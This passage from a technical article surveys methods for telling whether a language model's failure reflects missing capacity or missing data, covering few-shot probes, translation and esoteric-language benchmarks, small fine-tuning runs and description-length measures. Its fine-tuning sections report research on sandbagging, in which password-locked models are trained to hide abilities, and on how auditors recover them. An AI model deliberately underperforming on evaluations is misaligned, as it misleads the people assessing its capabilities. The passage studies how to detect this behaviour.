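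Both controls are easy to add to any few-shot probe with a fixed set of answers. If scrambled answers produce the same gain as correct ones, the model had probably already learned the task. If only correct answers help, they supplied information the model lacked, though perhaps only the names of the classes.

More recently, de Wynter tried to exclude prior knowledge altogether by writing tasks in arbitrary symbols. De Wynter defined learning as keeping error low even when the test cases come from a different distribution than the examples. In-context learning (improving from examples in the prompt) meets this definition in theory, but the models met it only partly. Their best average accuracy was 94% for spotting a fixed string, 61% for checking whether one string is another reversed, and 16% for working out the balance in a vending machine. Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like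 the examples, and it fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts. The tests excluded reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought by default, so these scores are weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built patterns out of random tokens, so that the patterns were unlikely to have occurred in any training text. In one task, each example was a list of tokens followed by a copy of the token at a fixed position in the list, and the model had to pick the token at the same position in a new list. Models from the open Pythia family could follow such patterns, so they were not simply recalling training text. But they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens, whereas a general procedure for copying from a position would work equally well with any token. A probe full of unusual words or symbols may therefore understate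 what a model can do with common ones.

### A language from one grammar book

*Machine Translation from One Book* (Tanzer et al., 2024) used an open-book probe to test models on Kalamang, a newly documented language that was missing from their training data. It reported that models could translate between Kalamang and English when the prompt included a grammar of the language. The models seemed to learn Kalamang from its rules, much as a linguist might.

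Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the book was responsible. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash either the book's translated sentences and words or its grammatical explanations, and tested it on 100 sentences. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the characters and words overlap with a reference translation.

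| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Translated sentences with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar sentences for each word of the question | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

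The explanations make up about four fifths of the book. Adding them to the translated material raised scores by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered them by 0.3 for translation into English. Aycock and colleagues attribute even the 3.6-point gain to vocabulary, because the share of test words that appear in the prompt predicts the scores well for every kind of prompt. The same relationship fits the gain from the explanations alone, since they contain Kalamang words. This is a correlation across a few prompts, so the explanations may still contribute a little.

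The results fit a diagnosis of missing data quite well. Supplying Kalamang words and sentences tripled the score without changing the weights. Adding 400 more translated sentences to the whole-book prompt raised the scores further, to 43.7 for translation into Kalamang and 46.1 for translation into English. But the probe did not show the model applying rules it had read.

The model still seems able to use grammar in other tasks. Aycock and colleagues also asked Gemini to label the parts of Kalamang words with their meanings and grammatical functions. It got 40.1% right with the whole book, 45.4% with the translated material alone, and 46.1% with that material and a plain list of the language's features, such as its word order. With only 447 words tested, the difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. In another test, the model had to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled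 ones, and the list of features raised the score by up to 3 points. Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical knowledge if it comes in a suitable form and the task calls for it. This seems right, but it rests on small differences.

Later work mostly agrees about translation. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites a study in which grammatical information did not improve translation and chain-of-thought prompting made it worse. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), which studies Manchu, did find individual sentences where an explanation could help. Models may also be able to learn to use a grammar book. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes training them to do so with prompts that combine dictionary entries, translated sentences and a grammar excerpt. Some of the test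 languages were unrelated to any in that training.

### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

A tester can keep a coding problem the same and change only the language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. Sharma and Chopra then asked for solutions in five languages invented largely as curiosities. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a tape of memory cells, Befunge-98 programs run in two dimensions across a grid, and Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions.

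No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages, although the prompt included the language's documentation. That best score came from letting a model see the error and revise its program up to five times. Three solved examples added at most 0.8 points on average, well within chance variation, and eight separate attempts at each problem helped little. Sharma and Chopra called the result "a real capability ceiling" and thought the most likely cause was scarce training data. GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, listed 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

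Scarce training data is a plausible cause of the low scores, but these languages are also hard by design, and the comparison with Python cannot separate the two causes. Sharma and Chopra reply that models do well on olympiad mathematics and other very hard problems, so difficulty alone would not lower accuracy this much. But success on those problems doesn't settle whether Brainfuck is hard to write. The project counts also don't match the scores within the five languages. Whitespace had 125 projects and Befunge-98 had 86, yet every model scored zero on Whitespace while several solved some Befunge-98 problems. Sharma and Chopra accept that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment, for example one that varies how much of an invented language of matched difficulty appears in training.

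Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), from the same laboratory, repeated the test with models working as agents, and scores rose above the earlier ceiling. An agent could edit files, run programs as often as it liked and submit up to three solutions per problem. It worked through all 80 problems in one session, so it could reuse tools it had built earlier. The table gives the percentage of problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved at its highest reasoning setting. The agent test left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

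| Language | Documentation only | Plus three examples | Documentation and up to five revisions | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 100 |

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it by hand. On one Brainfuck problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. The generator could name memory cells and reuse pieces of code, which anyone writing Brainfuck by hand has to keep track of unaided.

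When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Much of their earlier success had therefore come from using Python. But 29 is still far more than the two problems GPT-5.4 had solved from the documentation alone, so the original test had understated even its ability to write Brainfuck directly. The model improved without extra training data, though more Brainfuck in training might still let it write correct programs on the first attempt.

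Sharma and colleagues gave weaker agents two kinds of help. With a written description of the generator strategy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems. When they also supplied a small library of Python code for building generators, with no solved problems in it, Sonnet solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the description, and to 53 when the library was added. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 4 to only 7 with both.

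It is debatable whether Sonnet "had" the ability before it received the library, because working code is close to the kind of prompt that Greenblatt and colleagues' definition excludes. But Haiku had the same code and could not use it, so Sonnet must have contributed something that Haiku lacked. The experiment does not show whether Haiku lacked it because of its size or its training.

### Leaked tasks, long prompts and multiple choice

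"Few-shot" suggests that a model has seen only the few examples in its prompt, but its training may have included thousands more. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) tested 12 models, up to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets against a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Models were far more likely to beat the baseline on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones. On later datasets with no sign of a leak, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin, with or without examples in the prompt. The newer datasets were not harder for models fine-tuned on them, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

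Testing a model on a dataset released after its training cut-off does not fully rule out contamination. GPT-3 models did suspiciously well on one such dataset, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI had trained on the dataset authors' earlier experiments with GPT-3. If similar problems leaked but the test answers did not, the model's skill may be real, but it did not come from the examples in the prompt.

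Prompt length is a particular problem in open-book probes. The Kalamang book was too long for Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Even when the whole text fits, a model has to find the relevant lines. Gemini translated better into Kalamang with 800 tokens of well-chosen sentences than with the whole book. So when a model fails with a manual in its prompt, the tester should try again with only the relevant page. If accuracy jumps, the model had trouble finding the information.

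Multiple-choice questions are convenient for drawing few-shot curves, but a model can score well on them for the wrong reasons. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2024 finding by Gupta and colleagues that reordering the options lowered accuracy by up to 13% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Min and colleagues found that putting random answers in the examples lowered scores on multiple-choice tasks by only 1.7 points on average, so a rising curve on such tasks is weak evidence that a model learned anything from the examples. Testers can shuffle the options between runs or ask for the answer without offering options. Code is safer in this respect because a program in *EsoLang-Bench* has to produce exactly the right output on six tests, which a lucky guess will almost never do.

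## Small fine-tuning runs

A small fine-tuning run falls between changing the prompt and pretraining a new model. The tester trains the model further on between one and about a thousand examples of the failed task, then checks whether it still fails. If it now succeeds, missing data becomes a plausible cause of the original failure. Concluding from continued failure that the model cannot do the task is a much weaker inference.

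### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, set out to explain why models fail on challenge datasets. Researchers build these by altering ordinary test questions in ways that mislead models but not people. A model might fail them because its training data contained nothing similar, or because models of its kind cannot handle the feature in question. To find out which, Liu and colleagues gave each model a small dose of the challenge data, much as a vaccine contains a little of the pathogen:

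1. Train the model on the original dataset, then test it on new original questions and on challenge questions. The difference between the two scores is the gap.
2. Continue training on a few challenge examples. Stop when accuracy on a separate set of original questions has not improved for five passes.
3. Test the model again on both kinds of question.

They repeated this with different numbers of challenge examples, up to 1,000, and drew a different conclusion from each of three outcomes:

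- The challenge score rises to about the level of the original score, which stays high. The original training data lacked variety, and the model can handle the challenge.
- Neither score changes. The challenge has exposed a fundamental weakness in the model, which cannot adapt even after some exposure.
- The original score falls, whether or not the challenge score rises. The two datasets conflict somehow, perhaps because they contain different proportions of each answer or because accidental patterns in one of them give answers away.

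Five of the six challenge datasets test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The models tested on these were ESIM and the decomposable attention model, two small networks that predate today's large pretrained models. The sixth dataset, Adversarial SQuAD, tests reading comprehension, and the models tested on it were two other small networks, BiDAF and QANet.

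| Challenge dataset | What is different | Challenge score after fine-tuning | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the second sentence | Over 90% of the gap closes with 100 examples (ESIM) | Stays high |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the second sentence | Over 90% of the gap closes with 100 examples (ESIM) | Stays high |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word, such as "ordets" | Little change | Little change |
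| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the first sentence | Little change | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | The whole gap closes with 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (decomposable attention) | Falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | Over 60% of the gap closes with 400 examples (BiDAF) | Falls by 7% |

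The diagnosis of missing data is convincing for word overlap and negation. A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of the original training set, far too few to teach a network what negation means. The models could already judge the sentences and only had to learn that the added phrase was irrelevant. But the fine-tuning examples all contained the same phrase, so a high score doesn't show that the models would ignore a different irrelevant phrase, such as "and water is wet".

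There is less evidence for a fundamental weakness. ESIM's initial gap on length mismatch was only 2.5%, so there was little to close. The spelling result is stronger, because a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter did no better, but it covers only small networks and at most 1,000 examples. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) nevertheless applies the same method and still treats an unchanged score as a sign of limitations in the model's architecture or design.

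### Three rules that score 82%

The numerical results looked odd. Naik and colleagues, who built the dataset, had concluded that ESIM could not reason about numbers, yet 100 examples were enough to close the gap. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that so few examples had taught the model algebra, so they searched the dataset for an easier route and found that three rules answer most of it:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
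- If the second sentence contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral", meaning that it neither follows nor contradicts. This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
- If only the first sentence contains one, answer "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows. This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

Together, the rules get 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs right, or 82%, compared with 33% for guessing. They don't use the numbers in the sentences. In one pair, Tim has 350 pounds of cement in the first sentence and less than 750 pounds in the second. The second sentence follows from the first, because 350 is less than 750, but the rules label the pair "neutral".

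A model could therefore close the gap without learning any arithmetic. This would also explain the fall in the original score, since "more than" doesn't indicate a neutral pair in ordinary text. Liu and colleagues offer the rules only as a possible explanation, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the networks used them. Testing the fine-tuned models on pairs where the rules and the arithmetic disagree, like the one about cement, would help settle the question.

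Adversarial SQuAD has a similar flaw. The misleading sentence always comes last, and Jia and Liang, who created the dataset, had already shown that models trained on it learn to ignore the last sentence. This lowers their scores on ordinary passages, where the last sentence may contain the answer.

A fall in the original score is a useful warning of a shortcut, but some shortcuts cause no fall. A model that learns to skip the words "and true is true" loses no accuracy on ordinary sentences, which never contain them. The method is also uninformative when nearly all challenge questions have the same answer. Every example in Naik and colleagues' antonym dataset is a contradiction, so a model could get every question right by always answering "contradiction".

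### Password-locked models

When a model fails a challenge dataset, nobody knows the cause in advance, so it is hard to tell how often inoculation diagnoses it correctly. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, whose failures have a known cause. They fine-tuned language models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with a billion parameters, whenever the password was missing from the prompt. Testers can use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability, then try to recover it without the password.

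The researchers used four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the error in a faulty program, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four.

Bringing out a model's ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, took a few hundred training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice examples contain less information and are easier to memorise. The right choice among four options provides at most two bits of information, while a complete solution shows the model what kind of work to do. A small run on multiple-choice questions may therefore miss an ability that a single worked solution would have brought out.

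Demonstrations from one kind of problem usually restored performance on other kinds too. After fine-tuning on 512 mathematics problems from a single topic or difficulty level, the models solved other kinds of mathematics problems as well as if the demonstrations had included every kind. Recovery also spread between mathematics and programming in a model with both abilities locked, but it was less even across MMLU's subjects. This transfer is useful evidence because a shortcut specific to one kind of problem would be unlikely to help with the others.

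The method worked less well with poor demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often remained far below their performance with the password, and more demonstrations did not help. Even good answers can be hard to imitate. When the task was to explain faulty programs, training on GPT-4's reference answers left the locked model far below its performance with the password. Training on answers from the strong model it had learned to copy closed the gap. A tester who saw only the GPT-4 result might have mistaken the model's score for the limit of its ability.

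Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the abilities without demonstrations, using only a score for each of the model's own attempts. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This kind of training recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and program explanations if the locked model sometimes succeeded at the start. It did worse on mathematics, where a model imitating its billion-parameter counterpart produced too few correct answers to learn from.

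These locked abilities were unusually easy to recover because the models had just learned to do the tasks well, and only a little further training hid the skill. To measure the effect, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny transformers of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that learned the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it afterwards. The total was still small, but the researchers warn that ordinary failures, where good answers are less prominent in the model, may need far more examples.

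### Later tests of locked models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a 70-billion-parameter model under harder conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partner organisations trained five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify which models underperformed. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in all of them.

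However, the same training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too. Even with fine-tuning allowed, the second team classified only two of the five correctly. A gain from a small run therefore doesn't prove that someone hid the ability or that the model was withholding it. The model could also have improved because it was weak on a format or lacked practice.

Taylor and colleagues also found that demonstrations from tasks on which the models were not underperforming did not restore the hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues did report transfer, but their demonstrations came from problems covered by the lock. A tester who suspects a hidden ability should include examples of the failed task itself rather than rely on easier ones.

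Multiple-choice results have varied. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with passwords. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the difference between the locked and unlocked scores, depending on the model. A value above 100% means the fine-tuned model outscored the same model given its password.

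Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, had much less success fine-tuning two locked Mistral models. The models averaged only 28% and 18% after all their weights were fine-tuned, but 58% and 51% with no training and five solved examples in the prompt. A fine-tuning run can therefore miss an ability that an ordinary few-shot prompt reveals.

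The outcome of a very small run can also depend on luck. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3 to answer badly, then fine-tuned it on correct answers while leaving the instruction in place. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over five runs. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

| Correct demonstrations | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
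|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 18 |
| 4 | 64 ± 19 | 77 ± 32 |
| 8 | 66 ± 13 | 79 ± 25 |
| 16 | 74 ± 2 | 92 ± 1 |

With four demonstrations, the spread on ARC-Challenge was so wide that at least one of the five runs must have scored below 50%. Someone who had done only that run would have greatly underestimated the model. With 16 demonstrations, the runs had nearly the same scores.

### When a small run does not help

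The locked models show that a fine-tuning run can fail even when the model has the capacity for the task. Le and colleagues built a second, tougher lock to resist elicitation. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance, although the model's accuracy with the password was within four points of its normal level. An evaluator who used only fine-tuning and didn't have the password would have concluded that the model lacked an ability that was almost intact.

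This lock was deliberate, but ordinary training can also fail. Bai and colleagues' model had enough capacity for multiplication but needed a different training method, so a few hundred more problems in the standard format would surely not have helped.

A large pretrained model can also fail to learn examples it was fine-tuned on. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ten datasets until training converged, then tested them on the same examples. To make scoring easy, they turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer among several plausible wrong ones. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than 20% of its attempts, which with five attempts means never. On average, 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned.

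Xue and colleagues attribute these failures to five causes. The table lists a sign of each cause and the gain in accuracy from the remedy they tried for it. The gains come from different datasets, so they do not show which cause matters most.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing background knowledge | Before fine-tuning, the model almost never gets the underlying facts right, even in ten attempts | Further pretraining on background documents | 7.9 to 8.7 |
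| Conflict with what the model learned earlier | Before fine-tuning, the model is confident of a wrong answer | Further pretraining on verified documents | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Contradictory fine-tuning examples | Similar questions have incompatible answers | Remove wrong examples and keep incompatible ones in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Forgetting of earlier examples | Reversing the order of the datasets changes which ones the model fails | Shuffle the examples and repeat those on which accuracy drops | 1.2 to 1.5 |
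| Too little training on rare or complex patterns | Accuracy on separate questions is still rising when training stops | Train for longer, until that accuracy stops rising | 1.8 to 1.9 |

The experiment on missing background knowledge is the most directly relevant to capacity. Xue and colleagues first increased training from two passes to ten on four datasets of medical, legal, technical and financial questions. This raised the share of learned examples by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. On the medical questions, the share rose from 65.3% to 66.8%.

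They then collected about 20 documents on each subject the model did not know, deliberately leaving out direct content from the failed examples. They mixed these documents with four times as much general text, continued pretraining on the mixture, and repeated the fine-tuning. The share of learned examples rose by 15.5 to 18 percentage points compared with the original two passes, reaching 82.1% on the medical questions. The architecture and number of parameters had not changed, so the model had failed to learn many of the examples because it lacked background knowledge that repeating them did not supply.

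The other four explanations are more tentative. The gains are small, and a remedy can help for reasons unrelated to the supposed cause. Shuffling the examples, for instance, is good practice even when the model has forgotten nothing. Converting free-form answers to multiple choice may also introduce errors, since a "wrong" option can be partly right. Most of the models were older ones with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the 15.3% figure may not apply to current systems. Still, the causes are general enough to be worth checking whenever a run fails.

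The first check is the model's score on the fine-tuning examples. A model with billions of parameters can easily memorise a hundred short answers. If it still gets them wrong, the cause is more likely to be the learning rate, the number of passes or contradictory answers than a lack of capacity. If it gets them right but fails on new questions, it has memorised the answers or learned too narrow a rule, and more varied examples might help.

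### A protocol for small runs

A fine-tuning test is much more informative with a few controls, most of which need little extra compute. The tester should begin with a few-shot probe and keep its settings and answer format throughout. The rest can proceed as follows:

1. Use several dataset sizes, such as 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 examples, with each smaller set contained in the next. Do at least five runs at every size, with different examples and random seeds, and report the spread as well as the average. Where possible, use complete worked answers, unless the question is whether the model can answer without working. Choose the learning rate on separate questions. Liu and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the best challenge score, which makes their successes look slightly better, though it also makes their failures more convincing.

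2. Hold out whole subtypes of the task, as well as individual questions. If the training examples add "and true is true", some test questions should add a different irrelevant phrase. Test the original task again too, because a fall may mean that the model has learned a shortcut or forgotten something useful.

3. Measure how far a shortcut can go. The tester can write simple rules, or train a small classifier on only part of each question, such as the second sentence. If this baseline scores 82%, then 85% from the fine-tuned model says little about the intended skill. Questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer are more informative, and the tester should report them separately.

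4. Repeat the run on random data. Give the model the same questions with shuffled answers, for the same number of training steps. Any gain that remains comes from practice with the format or from the disturbance of training, and not from correct answers. The effect is real. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on nothing but the weak model's poor answers, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Only the difference between the correct and shuffled runs counts as evidence that the correct answers helped.

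5. Train the same architecture from scratch on the same examples. If a model with random initial weights does as well as the pretrained one, the examples are enough to teach the task, and success says nothing about what the pretrained model already knew. This works best for artificial tasks such as applying functions to numbers. On questions in English, the new model will fail because it cannot read, so a better comparison is a model pretrained on ordinary text without the subject, which may need far more than a small run to catch up.

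A fine-tuning run rules out missing capacity if the model succeeds on new subtypes, beats the shortcut baseline and gains little from training on shuffled answers. This conclusion has the same limits on problem size and tokens as one from a successful few-shot probe. It also leaves open whether the examples taught the skill or revealed it, which some researchers study by measuring how much information the fine-tuning supplied.

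If results are flat across all sizes, the tester should train further before drawing any conclusion about capacity. If the model has not fitted its training examples, the tester should change the training settings and check the examples for contradictory answers. If it has, the next steps are to train on background documents of the kind Xue and colleagues used, then on worked solutions or another answer format. The tester can then repeat the same runs with a larger model. If the larger model succeeds where the smaller one failed at every step, a lack of parameters becomes a likely explanation, though the larger model may simply have been easier to train.

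## Whether training revealed a skill or taught it

Greenblatt and colleagues could unlock their password-locked models with a handful of demonstrations, so a tester might call a skill latent, not newly taught, if the model needs only a few examples to show it. Examples differ greatly in how much information they contain, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) counts bits instead of examples.

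### Description length

The idea comes from data compression. If a model assigns probability p to the correct answer, a code built on the model's predictions needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that answer. That is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and about 0.014 bits for 0.99. The same number is the model's loss on the answer, so better predictions give shorter codes.

Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of a pretrained model and have agreed on every detail of how to fine-tune it. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She wants Bob to end up with the same fine-tuned model as hers. She could send him billions of weights, but sending the answers takes far fewer bits:

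1. Alice encodes the first answer with the current model's probabilities and sends it.
2. Bob decodes it with his copy of the model.
3. Both train on that example in the same way, so their copies stay identical.
4. They go on to the next answer, which usually costs less because the model has improved.

The total cost is the sequential, or "prequential", minimum description length (MDL). Write xᵢ for the i-th question, yᵢ for its answer, θᵢ₋₁ for the weights after i − 1 examples and ℓ for the loss in bits. For n examples,

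MDL = ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ)

Some of these bits are noise that will never help with another question. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what n new answers would cost with the finished model θ*, whose average loss on test questions is L_test(θ*). The result is the excess description length:

EDL = MDL − n · L_test(θ*)

EDL estimates how much information the model has taken from the training answers and can use on new questions. Training may continue for more passes over the data before the test, because Bob needs no further messages to run them. A tester can get both terms from the training log and an ordinary test set.

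In this invented example, two models start by guessing among four options, which gives a loss of two bits per answer, and both finish with a test loss of 0.2 bits. One already has the skill and only has to learn what the task is. Its loss is 2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 bits on the first four answers, and 0.2 bits on every later one. The other learns the skill from scratch, so its loss falls slowly.

| Examples | EDL if the skill was present | Per example | EDL if the skill was absent | Per example |
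|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.5 | 0.63 | 7.8 − 4 × 1.9 = 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 5.7 − 16 × 0.2 = 2.5 | 0.16 | 28.2 − 16 × 1.5 = 4.2 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 15.3 − 64 × 0.2 = 2.5 | 0.04 | 76.2 − 64 × 0.5 = 44.2 | 0.69 |
| 256 | 53.7 − 256 × 0.2 = 2.5 | 0.01 | 133.8 − 256 × 0.2 = 82.6 | 0.32 |

The two models have the same loss before training and after 256 examples, but the second has absorbed 33 times as much information.

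### What eliciting and teaching look like

Donoway and colleagues use five toy models to explain how EDL behaves. In the simplest, the answers are random. A model can memorise them, but with k equally likely answers, each one takes log₂ k bits to encode in both training and the test, so the EDL is zero. The researchers confirmed this by shuffling real answers, which reduced the EDL to nearly zero.

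In another toy model, a learner knows eight rules, each of which gives a different answer to the first question. Seeing the correct answer provides three bits and shows which rule applies. Every later answer adds no bits, so the EDL stays at three bits however many examples follow. Donoway and colleagues think elicitation works similarly. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which kind of reply the questioner wants.

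Teaching is more like collecting a set of coupons. Suppose a skill consists of K separate concepts, each example shows one of them at random, and seeing a concept once lowers the loss on it by Δ bits. The expected EDL per example is then approximately

EDL/n = (KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

This starts low because a model that has seen only a few concepts still does badly on most new questions. It peaks at about n = 1.79K examples, where K is the number of concepts, when the model has seen about 83% of them. It then falls as examples repeat concepts the model has already seen. With 100 concepts, the peak comes at about 179 examples.

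The remaining two toy models show how the measure can mislead. A rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the questions adds only about πΔ bits per example, so a skill that few questions require looks small. Models also learn an answer format quickly, which can distort the early part of the curve. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

This gives ways to tell the two cases apart. When training elicits a skill, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, and the total is small compared with the improvement. When training teaches a skill, EDL per example may rise at first, and the total is large. A third sign involves adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. An adapter does worse than full fine-tuning once it has to absorb too many bits per trainable weight. The threshold was about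 0.01 to 0.1 bits for eliciting and more than 1 bit for teaching, though nobody has yet explained these values.

The best evidence for the signatures comes from an experiment in which researchers changed what the model knew beforehand. When they first taught it multiplication in another notation, the task's signature changed from teaching to eliciting, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, an empirical study of EDL, reports similar patterns in reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many of its cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach much of its best performance.

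A low EDL still doesn't prove that the model had the skill before training. Some skills take few bits to teach, and so do shortcuts. The three "more than" rules that score 82% on the numerical reasoning dataset would take very few bits, and EDL does not distinguish between a model that learned them and one that learned to compare numbers. EDL also depends on the training algorithm. A lower learning rate makes the loss fall more slowly, which can raise the description length and make a latent skill look more like a taught one.

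The test can also mislead if its smallest dataset is too large. In the coupon model, the curve for a skill with eight concepts peaks at about 14 examples, so a tester who started with 16 would see only the decline and might conclude that the skill was latent. Starting with one or two examples is safer, as is comparing the curve with that of a model known to lack the skill.

### How few parameters are enough

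In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues used a cruder limit on information: they restricted how many of a model's parameters could change during fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of trained parameters grew, the recovered share followed an S-shaped logistic curve across tasks, model sizes and model families.

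Even at 32 bits each, a hundred parameters hold only 400 bytes, or about five lines of text. Complicated knowledge does not fit in that space, so most of what the fine-tuned model used must have been in the weights that stayed fixed. However, if a model fails mainly because it answers in the wrong format, fine-tuning could close half the gap just by correcting the format, which would be little evidence about harder skills.

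The size of the original model also matters. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 pieces of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting such reasoning. The smaller models may have lacked the underlying skills, or they may have had them but needed more examples to use them.

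### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Donoway and colleagues' framework does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Because the model trains only on its own attempts, researchers disagree about whether it can learn anything fundamentally new this way.

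Much of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since p is unknown, a tester makes n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that are correct. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

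To estimate pass@k for one problem, the tester subtracts from 1 the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The tester then averages over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems that the model solves only occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results, in percent, from one run of Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics.

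| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
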